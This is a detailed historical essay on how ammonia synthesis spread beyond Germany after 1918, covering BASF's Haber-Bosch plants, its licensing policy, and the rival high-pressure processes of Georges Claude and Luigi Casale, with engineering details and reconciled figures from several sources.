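# The spread of ammonia synthesis after 1918 and the end of Germany's monopoly

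## What Germany alone could do in 1918

Ammonia synthesis combines nitrogen and hydrogen gas directly into ammonia over a catalyst at high pressure. Most nitrogen fertilizer is made from ammonia. According to *1921–2021*, a history of ammonia made with renewable power (Rouwenhorst, Travis and Lefferts, 2022), ammonia synthesis sustains about half of the world's population. Fritz Haber, a physical chemist at Karlsruhe, got the reaction to run continuously on a laboratory bench in 1909. Carl Bosch, an engineer at BASF, then Germany's largest chemical company, scaled the process up to a factory at Oppau, near Ludwigshafen on the Rhine, which started up in September 1913. Until 1920 nobody outside Germany made ammonia this way on an industrial scale. By 1930 factories in Italy, France, Britain, Japan, the United States and several other countries did, many using processes that BASF did not own.

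In 1918 Germany's monopoly covered only one method of turning the nitrogen of the air into fertilizer and explosives, BASF's process, which needed little more than coal, air and water. Other countries could also make these products from the air, but by older methods that depended on cheap electricity.

### Why farms and armies needed nitrogen

Nitrogen makes up about four-fifths of the air, but crops cannot use the gas because the two atoms in each molecule are bound so tightly that it reacts with almost nothing. They need "fixed" nitrogen, meaning nitrogen bound into a compound such as a nitrate or ammonia. Armies needed it too, for the nitric acid that turns toluene into TNT and phenol into picric acid, the two explosives that filled the shells of the First World War. A country short of fixed nitrogen therefore had to choose between growing food and making ammunition. Germany faced that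 choice in September 1916, when the office of Paul von Hindenburg, joint head of the army's general staff, demanded that the government cut the nitrogen going to farms.

Until 1914 about two-thirds of the world's nitrogen fertilizer came from the Atacama Desert in northern Chile. Workers there crushed a mineral called caliche, dissolved it in steam-heated tanks and let sodium nitrate crystallise out. *The Synthetic Nitrogen Industry in World War I* (Travis, 2015) reports that exports from the two main provinces rose from 226,090 tons in 1880 to 1,065,277 tons in 1890. In 1898 the British chemist William Crookes warned that the deposits would run out and that wheat harvests would then be too small to feed Europe. Some contemporaries thought he was exaggerating, and estimates of the reserves ran from two decades to more than a century. The worry about being cut off from the nitrate was better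 founded. *Making Ammonia* (Johnson, 2022) points out that a country that lost access to it would be at an immediate disadvantage, and that the voyage to Europe took about three months. By the end of 1914 the Royal Navy had stopped the shipments to Germany.

Coal was the next largest source. Gas works and coke ovens heated coal without air, and some of the nitrogen in the coal came off as ammonia. The works absorbed it in sulphuric acid and sold the resulting ammonium sulphate as fertilizer. Britain alone produced 433,000 tons in 1913 and exported most of it. But the ammonia was a by-product, so its supply could not grow much faster than the demand for gas and coke.

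Two further processes, both in industrial use from 1905, took nitrogen from the air. The Norwegians Kristian Birkeland and Samuel Eyde blew air through a disc of electric flame at 2,000 to 3,000 °C, where a little of the nitrogen combined with oxygen. The gas leaving their furnace held 2 to 3 per cent nitric oxide, which then reacted with oxygen and water to form nitric acid. Francisci and Travis (2024), in *The Early Development of the Casale Process*, put the consumption of this electric arc process at 61,000 kilowatt-hours per tonne of nitrogen, so the process made sense in few places other than Norway, which had cheap hydropower.

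The German chemists Adolph Frank and Nikodem Caro found a thriftier route. They started from calcium carbide, a product of lime and coke in an electric furnace, and reacted it with nitrogen:

CaC₂ + N₂ → CaCN₂ + C

Farmers could spread the resulting calcium cyanamide on the soil, or a factory could treat it with steam to release ammonia. The cyanamide process used about 12,000 kilowatt-hours per tonne of nitrogen, a fifth of what the arc process needed. Labourers had to break up ingots by hand, but the equipment was fairly simple. Italy, Norway, Japan and North America all had cyanamide plants before the war.

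### Tonnes of what?

Historical figures for this industry are easy to misread because some are weights of nitrogen, some of ammonia and some of finished fertilizer. Readers can convert between them using the formula weights.

| One tonne of | as nitrogen | as ammonia | as ammonium sulphate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen | 1 t | 1.22 t | 4.72 t |
| Ammonia | 0.82 t | 1 t | 3.88 t |
| Ammonium sulphate | 0.21 t | 0.26 t | 1 t |

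Estimates of Oppau's nitrogen output in 1916 depend heavily on which compound the tonnage refers to. Travis gives the factory's output once as 60,000 tons a year of ammonium nitrate and again, from Hindenburg's letter, as 5,000 tons a month of ammonia. Both come to 60,000 tons a year, but the first would contain about 21,000 tons of nitrogen and the second about 49,000.

### Why the reaction is hard

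On paper the synthesis is simple:

N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃

The synthesis is difficult because the reaction also runs in reverse, as the double arrow shows, breaking ammonia down into nitrogen and hydrogen. A mixture left long enough reaches an equilibrium in which the two reactions balance. Raising the pressure shifts this equilibrium towards ammonia, because the forward reaction turns four volumes of gas into two. Heating the mixture favours the breakdown, because the forward reaction gives off 46 kilojoules of heat for each mole of ammonia.

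For gases that behave ideally, the balance obeys the equation

K = p(NH₃)² / [p(N₂) × p(H₂)³]

where each p is the pressure that one gas contributes and K is a constant that depends only on temperature. If the mixture starts with three parts hydrogen to one part nitrogen, and x is the share of ammonia at equilibrium, the remaining 1 − x consists of one quarter nitrogen and three quarters hydrogen. Putting these into the equation, with P for the total pressure, gives

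x / (1 − x)² = 0.325 × P × √K

Published tables give K as about 1.45 × 10⁻⁵ at 500 °C, with pressures in atmospheres. Using this value in the equation gives the middle row below, and using the tabulated constants for 400 and 600 °C gives the other two rows.

| Temperature | Ammonia at 1 atmosphere | Ammonia at 200 atmospheres |
|---|---|---|
| 400 °C | 0.4% | 35% |
| 500 °C | 0.12% | 17% |
| 600 °C | 0.05% | 8% |

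The yields in the table are highest at low temperatures, but cold gas hardly reacts, because the bond inside the nitrogen molecule has to break first. Breaking it by heat alone takes several thousand degrees, at which almost no ammonia would survive. A catalyst, a solid on whose surface the bond breaks more easily, lowers the working temperature to a few hundred degrees, and a better catalyst lets the plant run cooler. Haber's contribution was to accept a compromise between yield and reaction speed. He worked at about 175 to 200 atmospheres and about 550 °C, with osmium or uranium as the catalyst, and used a pump to recirculate the unreacted gas. His bench apparatus converted about 5 per cent of the gas. In July 1909, with a BASF chemist watching, it produced two cubic centimetres of liquid ammonia a minute.

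### From coke to ammonia at Oppau

Hydrogen was the expensive ingredient. Bosch (1932), in *The development of the chemical high pressure method*, a Nobel lecture, called it the largest item in the cost of ammonia. There were two practical sources. One was electrolysis, the splitting of water with an electric current, which gives very pure hydrogen but in the 1920s used about 5.2 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre, or roughly 10,000 for each tonne of ammonia. The other was water gas, the mixture of hydrogen and carbon monoxide that forms when steam passes over red-hot coke:

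C + H₂O → CO + H₂

Rouwenhorst and colleagues estimate that making hydrogen from coal took about twice as much energy as making it by electrolysis, and it also required a great deal of purification equipment. But coal was cheap in Germany, and BASF chose coal-based water gas. Most of the industry did the same for years. In 1926–27, water gas supplied 89 per cent of the hydrogen used to make ammonia worldwide. Countries with hydropower but no coal had reason to choose electrolysis instead.

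Nitrogen came from coke as well. Air blown over hot coke loses its oxygen to the carbon and leaves producer gas, a mixture of nitrogen and carbon monoxide. Blending the two gases gave Oppau its nitrogen and hydrogen, along with a lot of carbon monoxide, which ruins the catalyst. At first BASF separated the hydrogen by extreme cooling. From 1915 it used a reaction that Bosch and a colleague, Wilhelm Wild, had developed, in which more steam, over an iron-chromium catalyst at 350 to 450 °C, turned the poison into additional hydrogen:

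CO + H₂O → CO₂ + H₂

Cleaning the gas took several more stages. The plant removed sulphur, another catalyst poison, and washed out the carbon dioxide with water at 25 atmospheres. This left about 2 per cent of carbon monoxide. The plant then compressed the gas to 200 atmospheres and absorbed the carbon monoxide in a solution of copper salts in ammonia. This last wash followed compression because, as Bosch explained, removing the last hundredth of a per cent is practically impossible at low pressure, where the solution meets so little of the gas, but very easy at 200 atmospheres.

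Bosch's team also had to replace the osmium and uranium catalysts Haber had used in the laboratory. The world's stock of osmium was only a few kilograms, and uranium failed at the slightest contact with oxygen or water. Alwin Mittasch's catalyst laboratory tested some 2,500 mixtures in more than 6,500 experiments. The best was iron with small amounts of other substances, called promoters. Iron alone had been a mediocre catalyst. The team supposed that the promoters formed a fine skeleton inside the metal that kept its surface from deteriorating, which proved broadly right.

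BASF's first two production converters, the steel tubes in which the gas reacted over the catalyst, each burst after 80 hours. Bosch, who had trained as a metallurgist, examined the wreckage under a microscope, which chemical engineers of the time rarely did. Hot hydrogen under pressure had soaked into the steel and combined with the carbon that gives it strength, forming methane and leaving the metal cracked and brittle. No affordable material would keep the hydrogen out, so in February 1911 Bosch divided the wall into two layers. A thin inner lining of soft iron, which had hardly any carbon to lose, held the gas in, and a thick outer jacket of ordinary steel carried the pressure. The little hydrogen that seeped through the lining escaped through small holes in the jacket before it could do damage.

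Even the lined converters exploded at first, because burners heated them from outside and the hot jackets gave way. BASF then heated them from inside by burning some of the hydrogen in the converter, a method it used until 1922. Larger converters eventually needed no heating once they were running, because the reaction gave off enough heat.

In normal operation, cold gas entered the converter at the bottom, picked up heat from the outgoing gas, rose through a central tube and came down through the catalyst at about 500 °C. According to Francisci and Travis, about 8 per cent of it became ammonia on each pass, well short of equilibrium because the gas did not stay in the converter long enough. The outgoing gas then passed through cooled coils with water, which dissolved the ammonia and left the hydrogen and nitrogen. Francisci and Travis say that Oppau condensed the ammonia by refrigeration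 from the start, but Bosch, who built the plant, describes using water and presents liquefaction as a later measure to save on transport. A pump returned the leftover gas to the converter with a fresh supply. At 8 per cent a pass, the average molecule went round about a dozen times. Argon from the air and stray methane would have built up in this loop, but the plant leaked just enough gas to keep their levels down.

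### What the patents left out

BASF patented much of this. Bosch's lecture lists German patents on the mixed catalysts (January 1910), the lined converter (February 1911), the production of hydrogen from water gas (1912) and alloy steels that resist hydrogen (from 1912). Hoechst, a rival dye manufacturer, tried to have the ammonia patents invalidated and lost in March 1912.

A competent engineer who had read all of BASF's patents still could not have built the Oppau plant. Travis reproduces one example, a British patent of 1910, with a drawing of a pressure vessel that has a cooling jacket, a catalyst and an outlet pipe. This was enough to establish BASF's claim but far too little to run a plant on. Engineers also had to know how to forge, machine and join a steel vessel eight metres long and weighing eight and a half tons, and where in the pipework hydrogen would attack next. They had to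 know how to prepare a catalyst that would last for months in impure gas. The copper solution for purifying the gas attacked iron until a BASF chemist, Carl Krauch, found a version that did not.

Compressors are perhaps the best example of what Germany alone could do in 1918, because no single invention lay behind them. Existing machines compressed air, so leaks hardly mattered and short stops did no harm. Leaking hydrogen costs money and can explode. The early machines ran for half a day at most, but after years of work BASF had 3,000-horsepower units that ran for six months between cleanings. The process needed that reliability because a stoppage anywhere upset the whole plant for hours. BASF also had to invent most of its gauges, including a recorder that detected one part of oxygen in ten thousand.

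However, BASF could not protect all of this knowledge through its own secrecy, because its suppliers also held some of it. Krupp, the steel and arms maker, machined converters, and the Berlin engineering firm Bamag supplied the special equipment for the hydrogen process.

### Oppau, Leuna and the Armistice

Haber reported the laboratory result to BASF in March 1909, the first lined converter ran in March 1911, and Oppau began production on 9 September 1913, at 20 tons of ammonia a day. Oppau made only fertilizer. By its own account in *Carl Bosch (1874–1940)*, BASF had no industrial process for turning ammonia into nitric acid when war broke out. In September 1914 Bosch promised the army such a process in return for state money and guaranteed purchases, and the nitric acid plant opened in May 1915.

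Oppau lay within reach of French aircraft, which first bombed it that same month. BASF and the government chose Leuna, near Merseburg in central Germany, for the second works, with brown coal close by. BASF dates the start of operations there to 1916. Travis writes that construction began in May 1916 and that the first trainload of ammonia left on 28 April 1917, and this chronology is more trustworthy because it is more detailed. A British estimate from just after the war put output by 1918 at 250 tons of ammonia a day at Oppau and 400 at Leuna. The combined rate is more than thirty times Oppau's opening rate and equivalent to close to 195,000 tons of nitrogen a year.

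Travis argues against the view, held at the time and since, that Haber's process kept Germany in the war, and the figures in Hindenburg's letter of September 1916 support him. Coke ovens were then supplying 8,000 tons of ammonia a month, cyanamide 4,700, and Haber's process at Oppau 5,000, a little over a quarter of the total. Germany came to depend on the process only in the last eighteen months of the war, when Leuna was running. The Allies never had to do without Chilean nitrate. Despite German submarines, they imported about two million tons of nitrate in 1915 and around three million in each of the next two years.

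The Allies had been trying in earnest to copy Germany's ammonia process since 1916, but no Allied factory was producing synthetic ammonia by the Armistice of 11 November 1918. British chemists had made small amounts in a London laboratory, and an American plant in Alabama was only partly complete and never worked properly. Germany had two full-scale works, the only staff in the world who knew how to run them, and five years of operating experience.

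### A process that was not for sale

After the war BASF meant to keep ammonia synthesis to itself. Rouwenhorst and colleagues write that it refused to share know-how with foreign firms and governments, and Francisci and Travis likewise say that it refused to license. These accounts are right about the general policy but a little too absolute, because BASF did share the process when it got something large enough in exchange or had no choice. At the Versailles negotiations the French threatened to have the ammonia works closed as arms factories. In November 1919 BASF gave the French government a licence, and the works stayed open.

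Later deals followed a similar logic. In 1929 I.G. Farben, the combine into which BASF had merged in 1925, let the Norwegian company Norsk Hydro replace most of its arc furnaces with the Haber-Bosch process. In return, I.G. Farben received a quarter of Norsk Hydro's shares and control over its output. These terms suggest I.G. Farben feared that an unrestricted licensee could take fertilizer customers from Oppau and Leuna for decades, a loss that a one-time licence fee and a small royalty would not make up for. Japanese users in the mid-1930s also had to accept strict conditions.

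Georges Claude in France and Luigi Casale in Italy, whose designs used several times BASF's pressure, both began working on ammonia synthesis in 1917, when the war ruled out a German licence anyway. The refusal therefore cannot have started their work, although both histories treat it as the reason foreign inventors developed their own processes. It surely encouraged those inventors and gave them customers.

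## The Claude process: four times the pressure and no recycling

The French engineer Georges Claude had made his name by liquefying air, which can then be distilled into oxygen and nitrogen. He cooled the air cheaply by compressing it and letting it drive a piston, so that it lost energy as work. According to Ernst (1928), in *Fixation of Atmospheric Nitrogen*, this took a pressure of about 30 atmospheres, while the rival German method, Linde's, took about 200. Claude had also helped to found Air Liquide, an industrial gas company. During the war its works at Montereau, south-east of Paris, made 400,000 cubic metres of hydrogen a year for military balloons. Claude therefore had access to both ingredients of ammonia, nitrogen and hydrogen, when he took up the synthesis in 1917.

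French chemists already knew roughly what pressure, temperature and catalyst BASF used. *La nouvelle chimie de l’azote dans l’entre-deux-guerres* (Emptoz, 2014) describes a war laboratory under Georges Urbain where Marcel Guichard and others tested 400 substances as possible catalysts. Claude concentrated on pressure instead. He later wrote that he had meant to challenge BASF's world monopoly and had wondered whether the company had chosen the best basis for its process.

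### Why 1,000 atmospheres

Claude's case for higher pressure rested on the equilibrium between ammonia and the nitrogen and hydrogen it is made from. His table gave 6.7 per cent ammonia at 100 atmospheres and 550 °C, and 11.9 per cent at 200 atmospheres. At 1,000 atmospheres and 536 °C the figure was 40 per cent. Claude told a Paris audience in 1920 that the ammonia content rose roughly in proportion to the pressure. He overstated the gain, though it was still large. Raising the pressure fivefold, from 200 to 1,000 atmospheres, a little more than tripled the ammonia content.

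The extra compression cost less than one might expect. For an ideal gas at constant temperature, the work of compressing one mole from pressure p₁ to p₂ is

W = RT ln(p₂/p₁)

where R is the gas constant and T the absolute temperature. Going from 100 to 1,000 atmospheres therefore takes no more work than going from 1 to 10. Atomistry's *Synthetic Ammonia*, an account that appears to date from the mid-1920s, puts the work at 200 and 1,000 atmospheres in the ratio 2.3 to 3, an increase of 30 per cent. Ernst reports that a Claude plant making five tons of ammonia a day needed a 290-horsepower drive for its compressor. That comes to about 1,000 kilowatt-hours a ton, a tenth of what it took to make the hydrogen by electrolysis.

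Ernst, who worked at the US government's Fixed Nitrogen Research Laboratory, thought there was more to gain from lower temperatures. By his figures, the equilibrium mixture contained about 10 per cent ammonia at 200 atmospheres and 600 °C. Raising the pressure to 900 atmospheres increased this to 30 per cent, while lowering the temperature to 400 °C at the original pressure increased it to nearly 40. This was a good reason to look for a catalyst that worked at lower temperatures, but it was little help to Claude in 1917, because even a decade later nobody could run a commercial plant below about 450 °C. Higher pressure required only machinery, and Air Liquide was already familiar with compressors.

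### How the plant worked

One compressor raised the mixture of nitrogen and hydrogen to 200 atmospheres, and a second raised it to the working pressure of 900 to 1,000 atmospheres. The gas then entered a converter much smaller than BASF's. It was two metres tall, with a 10-centimetre bore and walls about 10 centimetres thick. A thin tube down the middle held the iron catalyst.

Claude's converter tended to overheat, whereas BASF had struggled to keep its early converters hot. About 40 per cent of his gas reacted in one pass, against 8 per cent at Oppau, so each cubic metre gave off five times as much heat. Claude (1924) explained the problem in *Synthesis of Ammonia*, a patent application of March 1921. The incoming gas was supposed to cool the catalyst as it flowed along the outside of the catalyst tube and warmed up. But the metal tube conducted heat so well that the gas could already be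 hot when it reached the reacting zone. It then no longer cooled the catalyst, and the temperature kept climbing. Meanwhile the reaction stopped short of the far end of the tube, leaving part of the catalyst unused.

Claude's remedy was to wrap the tube in asbestos or another poor conductor. The gas then reached the catalyst at about 500 °C, the lowest temperature at which the reaction would start. An electric coil supplied any extra heat needed, and operators could inject cold gas at the hot end if the temperature rose out of control.

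From the converter the gas went to a cooler, where most of the ammonia turned to liquid. Ernst's figures show that gas at 0 °C holds 10 per cent ammonia vapour at 50 atmospheres but only a little over 2 per cent at 1,000. The high pressure therefore let Claude cool the gas with ordinary water, without a refrigerating plant. Liquid ammonia chills its surroundings when it evaporates, and Claude used this cooling to crystallise ammonium chloride, a fertilizer he made by combining ammonia synthesis with the Solvay process for soda. The chloride came from common salt, so the factory did not have to buy sulphuric acid.

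Claude sent the leftover gas on to another converter, with a cooler after each, rather than pumping it back into the same one as BASF did.

### Where the 85 per cent comes from

Rouwenhorst and colleagues put the conversion at about 40 per cent in the first pass and around 85 per cent over three converters. These figures do not agree, because three passes at 40 per cent each would leave 0.6³, or 22 per cent, of the gas unconverted, making the total conversion 78 per cent.

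According to Ernst, the plant had five converters. The first two each took half the fresh gas, which then passed through the other three in turn. With four stages each converting 40 per cent, 13 per cent of the gas (0.6⁴) would be left unconverted, giving a total conversion of 87 per cent. The table shows what happens to 200 volumes of gas at 40 per cent conversion per stage and at the 50 per cent Ernst assumed in his worked example.

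| | At 40% a pass | At 50% a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Entering stage 1 (two converters) | 200 | 200 |
| Entering stage 2 | 120 | 100 |
| Entering stage 3 | 72 | 50 |
| Entering stage 4 | 43 | 25 |
| Left over | 26 | 12.5 |
| Total converted | 87% | 94% |

The share of the gas that reacts is larger than the share of ammonia in the gas that comes out, because four volumes of nitrogen and hydrogen combine to form only two of ammonia. If 40 volumes out of 100 react, they make 20 volumes of ammonia, which is a quarter of the 80 volumes that come out. A conversion of 40 per cent is therefore the same result as an ammonia content of 25 per cent, the figure Atomistry gives for 1,000 atmospheres and 600 °C.

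Perhaps the 40 per cent was an ammonia content, like the equilibrium figure in Claude's table. If so, 57 per cent of the gas would have reacted in each pass, and three passes would have converted 92 per cent, more than the 85 per cent reported. Emptoz reports that Claude's trials reached a yield of 23 per cent in 1918. If this was the ammonia content, 37 per cent of the gas was reacting in each pass, and four passes would convert almost exactly 85 per cent. Most likely, the 85 per cent figure belongs to a four-stage plant, and a later writer counted the three single converters but overlooked the pair at the front.

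Ernst says that the plant returned the remainder to the apparatus that purified the hydrogen. "No recycling" is therefore true of the converters but not of the whole factory.

### What the design saved and what it cost

Claude's plant needed no circulation pump, no refrigeration and no towers for washing out the ammonia. It was also compact. The five converters of a five-ton plant had a combined internal volume of less than 80 litres, while a single converter at Leuna stood about 12 metres high and a metre across.

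Small units suited Air Liquide's intended source of hydrogen, coke-oven gas. About half of this gas is hydrogen, and Claude could separate it much as he separated air, by cooling the mixture until nearly everything else condensed. *An Improved Process for Combining the Production of Synthetic Ammonia*, a 1921 trade notice in Building Progress, put the yield at 250 to 300 cubic metres of gas per ton of coal and recommended the scheme for fairly small installations. On those figures, a coking plant that used 100 tons of coal a day had enough hydrogen for six or seven tonnes of ammonia a day, which was too little for a works like Oppau but about right for one of Claude's units.

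The main drawback of the process was the metal it required. BASF relied on a soft iron lining, but Claude wanted an alloy that could withstand the heat, hydrogen and pressure together. He turned to the metallurgists Charles-Édouard Guillaume and Pierre Chevenard, whose company, Commentry-Fourchambault, supplied alloys of nickel and chromium. According to Ernst, converter shells that engineers could not keep cool were made not of steel but of an alloy of 80 to 85 per cent nickel, with the rest chromium.

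Emptoz writes that the alloys were a success. Francisci and Travis, whose main interest is Casale, write that the outer walls of Claude's converters fractured, and that Casale was the first of BASF's rivals to achieve sustained performance. Both accounts could be true if the alloys were good enough for trials but not for years of service. The catalyst also wore out quickly. Ernst gives it a life of 300 hours, compared with about 40 days in Casale's process and well over a year for the best iron catalysts under milder conditions. A Claude plant in constant use would have had to replace the catalyst nearly thirty times a year.

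This history makes it hard to say when the process first worked. Emptoz dates the first production at Montereau to 1922, at about 1,200 tonnes a year. Rouwenhorst and colleagues say that trouble with the steel delayed the introduction of the process until the late 1920s. That cannot be right if introduction means commercial use, since Ernst reported in 1928 that Claude and Casale plants had replaced the cyanamide process in Japan. The late 1920s is a more plausible date for dependable operation on a larger scale.

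From around 1940 engineers rebuilt the process with a recycle loop, as in all the other versions. Claude's 1921 patent application had already mentioned returning the leftover gas with a pump. The loop removed the most distinctive feature of his layout, but the process kept its high pressure, and in 1952 an American engineering journal was still describing a "present-day Claude process" at 1,000 atmospheres.

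### Grande Paroisse and the licensees

In June 1919 Air Liquide founded the Société de la Grande Paroisse with Saint-Gobain, a glass and chemicals company, to exploit the process. Each put up half the capital. Saint-Gobain contributed its commercial network and Air Liquide its engineers. Claude joined the board, directed the research and received 2.5 per cent of the profits for his patents. He also publicised the process in eleven papers to the Academy of Sciences between 1919 and 1924 and in long technical articles in the trade press. BASF, which was not looking for licensees, published very little of this kind.

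Most of the French customers were coal companies with coke ovens. Emptoz gives these capacities for the late 1920s, without specifying whether the tonnes are of ammonia or of nitrogen:

| Site | Company | Tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Béthune | Mines de Béthune | 7,000 |
| Waziers | L'Ammoniaque synthétique | 4,000 |
| Decazeville | Commentry-Fourchambault | 3,000 |
| Saint-Étienne | Société houillère de Saint-Étienne | 1,500 |
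| Liévin | L'Ammoniaque de Liévin | 25,000 (under construction in 1928) |

Béthune came first, with its coke-oven hydrogen plant working by the end of 1921. The four finished plants had a combined capacity of 15,500 tonnes, less than half the 33,000 that Casale's process had in France by then. Emptoz puts Grande Paroisse's process at about a third of French production. His capacity figures support that share only if they exclude the state factory at Toulouse, which was to make 30,000 tonnes with the German process that much of French industry had not wanted. With Toulouse included, the share is a fifth.

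Grande Paroisse's list of 1 March 1929 included plants in Belgium, Italy, Spain, the United States, Japan, Poland, Czechoslovakia and even Germany. In Japan the licence went to the trading house Suzuki. Travis's *First Steps* recounts that the American chemical company Du Pont entered the ammonia business by acquiring Claude's process and Casale's. Du Pont's ammonia subsidiary, Lazote Inc., already owned one of Claude's patents, *Purification of Gases for Ammonia Synthesis* (1926), when it was granted.

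### How independent was the invention?

In January 1927 Nikodem Caro, co-inventor of the cyanamide process, gave a lecture in Berlin in which he accused other countries of stealing the German ammonia patents. Travis (2018) notes in *Non-BASF Ammonia Technologies* that Caro exempted only Claude and Casale, whom he credited with original innovations. The exemption carries some weight because Caro was otherwise hostile to the foreign processes.

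The dates support Claude. He filed his first patent on the synthesis on 31 March 1917 and four more before the Armistice. He joined an official French visit to Oppau only after the war, when he had already chosen the pressure and alloys and had a working trial plant. Much of what he used came from his own trade, including his method of separating hydrogen by cooling, which BASF had given up in 1915.

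Ernst was less impressed, calling Claude's process "but another method of operating" the same synthesis, and he said the same of Casale's. The chemistry was identical, and Claude's catalyst was promoted iron, the type BASF had found. Ernst also understood that every American company making synthetic ammonia, which would include Du Pont, held a licence under Haber's original patents. Claude replied that the ideas behind the German process had been French. He had a point, since the French chemist Henry Le Chatelier had tried the synthesis over iron at 200 atmospheres and 600 °C in 1901, but he did not turn it into an industry.

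Claude did his own engineering, but he started from what others had already established. In 1917 he knew that the synthesis worked on an industrial scale and roughly under what conditions, which BASF could not have known in 1909. This knowledge probably saved him years. He went from a first patent to commercial output in about five years. BASF had taken slightly less time to get from Haber's bench to Oppau, but Claude had a far smaller organisation and worked at several times the pressure.

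## The Casale process: the first rival sold worldwide

Luigi Casale filed his first ammonia patent in Italy on 18 July 1917, three and a half months after Claude filed his in France. Like Claude, he chose a pressure several times BASF's, but he kept BASF's recycle loop and found a way to make the converter from ordinary steel. In the early 1920s his was practically the only ammonia process that a foreign company could buy in working order.

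### Terni and Rumianca

Casale, born in 1882, studied chemistry at Turin under Arturo Miolati. He spent 1912 and 1913 in Berlin with Walther Nernst, a physical chemist whose work on gas equilibria closely paralleled Haber's. When Italy entered the war in 1915, he moved to Naples and researched poison gases until 1917, when a gaseous mercury compound caused the poisoning that eventually killed him at 44. He gave up war gases for nitrogen and soon joined Idros, a company at Terni, north of Rome. Francisci and Travis think that Miolati, a prominent member of the government's commissions on war materials, was behind both moves.

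Idros split water with hydroelectric power and sold the hydrogen to the navy for balloons and the oxygen to welders. Its president was René Leprestre, a Franco-American businessman from New York who had organised sales of American horses and mules to the European armies. By July 1917 Casale and the company's technical expert, Carlo Andreucci, had built a closed apparatus that recirculated the unreacted gas and produced a few kilograms of ammonia. According to later accounts, the converter was an old gun barrel from the battleship *Dante Alighieri*.

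Idros could not spare the hydrogen for anything larger. Carburo, the local cyanamide manufacturer, controlled nearly all the water rights around Terni, and Idros had only enough power for its military orders. In July 1918 Casale therefore made an arrangement with Rumianca, a chemical company in Piedmont. Rumianca made caustic soda and chlorine by electrolysis, which left it with unwanted by-product hydrogen, and it had idle compressors, pumps and pressure vessels. By May 1919 Casale had a unit there that could make 100 kilograms of ammonia a day, though it kept stopping.

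### Two contracts for one process

On 17 May 1919 Casale and Rumianca's chief executive, Alfonso Vitale, signed a five-year contract for a plant ten times as large. Rumianca would supply 3,000 cubic metres of hydrogen a day, enough for 1,070 kilograms of ammonia, and pay Casale 0.1 lire a kilogram. The contract depended on Rumianca having the machinery and hydrogen ready by 30 September. It also let Casale bring in outside investors.

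In July Leprestre took a group of Americans to the works, along with Giuseppe Bruni, a Milan professor who was to assess the process for them. The visitors heard that the plant had averaged 1,070 kilograms a day for three months, which was untrue. On 2 August Casale and Leprestre secretly signed a second contract that reserved the patents for the two of them. Casale would receive 500,000 lire, but only after he had revealed the catalyst recipe to Leprestre and two chemists and they had seen the catalyst work. The Americans would then put ten million lire into Rumianca, four times its share capital, for a plant making 20 tons a day. If Rumianca missed its deadline, Casale would return to Terni, where Leprestre would pay for the work and give him a fifth of the profits from the patents.

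Vitale probably found out within weeks. He began to obstruct Casale, and in September he objected that nobody had shown that the process worked on an industrial scale. The objection was reasonable, since hydrogen was cracking the converter whenever the steel got hotter than 400 °C. But Rumianca had not supplied the hydrogen it had promised. Casale left for Terni, and Rumianca sued him for breach of contract.

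The case lasted ten years. Courts found for Casale in 1922 and 1923. The final judgment, in April 1929, two years after his death, left Rumianca owing about 2.5 million lire, or about 2.6 million euros today. Bruni argued for Casale that Rumianca had deprived Casale of a two-year lead over his competitors. The court's experts accepted that Casale had lost his lead because of the delays, and held Rumianca responsible by two votes to one.

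Casale probably lost less than two years. He patented the converter he became known for in September 1920, after he had left Rumianca, and more time with the old one would not have stopped it from cracking. But he did lose the American money for the 20-ton plant, and Claude pulled ahead in the meantime. In February 1920 Claude's apparatus made six or seven litres of liquid ammonia an hour, roughly 100 kilograms a day. Casale's new unit at Terni reached 200 kilograms a day in April, but by November Claude's made 60 to 70 litres an hour, or about a ton a day.

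### A steel shell cooled by the incoming gas

Casale solved the cracking problem by keeping the converter's outer wall cool. At moderate temperatures, hydrogen attacks ordinary steel so slowly that it does little harm. Cool steel is also stronger.

His converter was a set of tubes, one inside another. Cold gas entered at the bottom and flowed up between the outer shell and a corrugated partition, so the shell touched only cold gas. At the top it turned and flowed down the other side of the partition, along the wall of the catalyst tube, picking up heat from the reaction inside. At the bottom it turned again and entered the catalyst. An electric heater ran through the middle of the catalyst.

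Francisci and Travis quote a statement that the shell never got hotter than 200 °C. It comes from the English edition of a handbook by the German chemical engineer Bruno Waeser. The London consultancy that acted as Casale's British agent was involved in that edition, so the exact figure may partly reflect salesmanship. The design itself was sound, since manufacturers kept using Casale's basic model, with few changes, until the 1950s.

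Casale also had to keep the catalyst from overheating. If no heat escapes, the mixture warms by about 8 °C for each percentage point of the gas that reacts, or about 60 °C for the 8 per cent at Oppau and more than 300 °C for the 40 per cent that Claude aimed at. Casale left some ammonia in the gas that the pump returned to the converter. This mixture was already part of the way to equilibrium, so it reacted more slowly and gave off less heat. Claude could hardly do the same, because without a loop he needed each pass to convert as much gas as possible.

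Travis puts the yield of Casale's process at 15 to 18 per cent per pass, against 5 to 8 per cent for Haber-Bosch. The higher yield meant much less pumping. A tonne of ammonia takes about 2,600 cubic metres of mixed gas, measured at ordinary pressure. To make it, between 33,000 and 53,000 cubic metres must be pumped through the converter at 5 to 8 per cent per pass, but only 15,000 to 18,000 at 15 to 18 per cent. If Travis's percentages are actually ammonia contents, the share of the gas reacting is nearly twice the stated figure in both processes, and the comparison still holds.

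Francisci and Travis add that the yield was higher than theory predicted. They cannot mean the theoretical equilibrium, since even the ideal-gas formula allows 38 per cent ammonia at 800 atmospheres and 500 °C. Casale was getting less than half the yield possible at his pressure. This was a sensible trade-off, because a durable converter was worth more to a customer than a few extra points of yield.

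The high pressure made refrigeration unnecessary, as in Claude's process. Casale also managed with about a seventh as much catalyst, and a less active one. In 1927 his company replaced some of the moving parts with an ejector, a nozzle in which a jet of gas drags other gas along with it.

Sources disagree about the pressure Casale used. Travis gives up to 850 atmospheres, and Francisci and Travis give 800 to 850. Rouwenhorst and colleagues give 800 to 1,000 bar (one bar is nearly one atmosphere) for Casale and Claude together. An undated newspaper report from Rome, *Fertilizer for Almost Nothing Seem Assured*, gives only 250 atmospheres. The higher figures fit better with a plant that needed no refrigeration. The reporter may have copied BASF's figure, or Casale may have kept the pressure secret. His 1917 patent specified the temperature but left out the pressure, presumably to make the process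 harder to copy.

### How Carburo cut off the power

Casale finished his new unit at Terni in June 1920, and Leprestre was satisfied and paid for a larger one. Idros now needed electricity for its compressors and for the cells that made the hydrogen, and its only supplier was the municipal power company. A 1910 agreement between Carburo and the town barred that company from selling power to chemical firms that competed with Carburo, and Carburo invoked it. Francisci and Travis suspect that Rumianca's vice-president, Lorenzo Allievi, had alerted Carburo after the quarrel.

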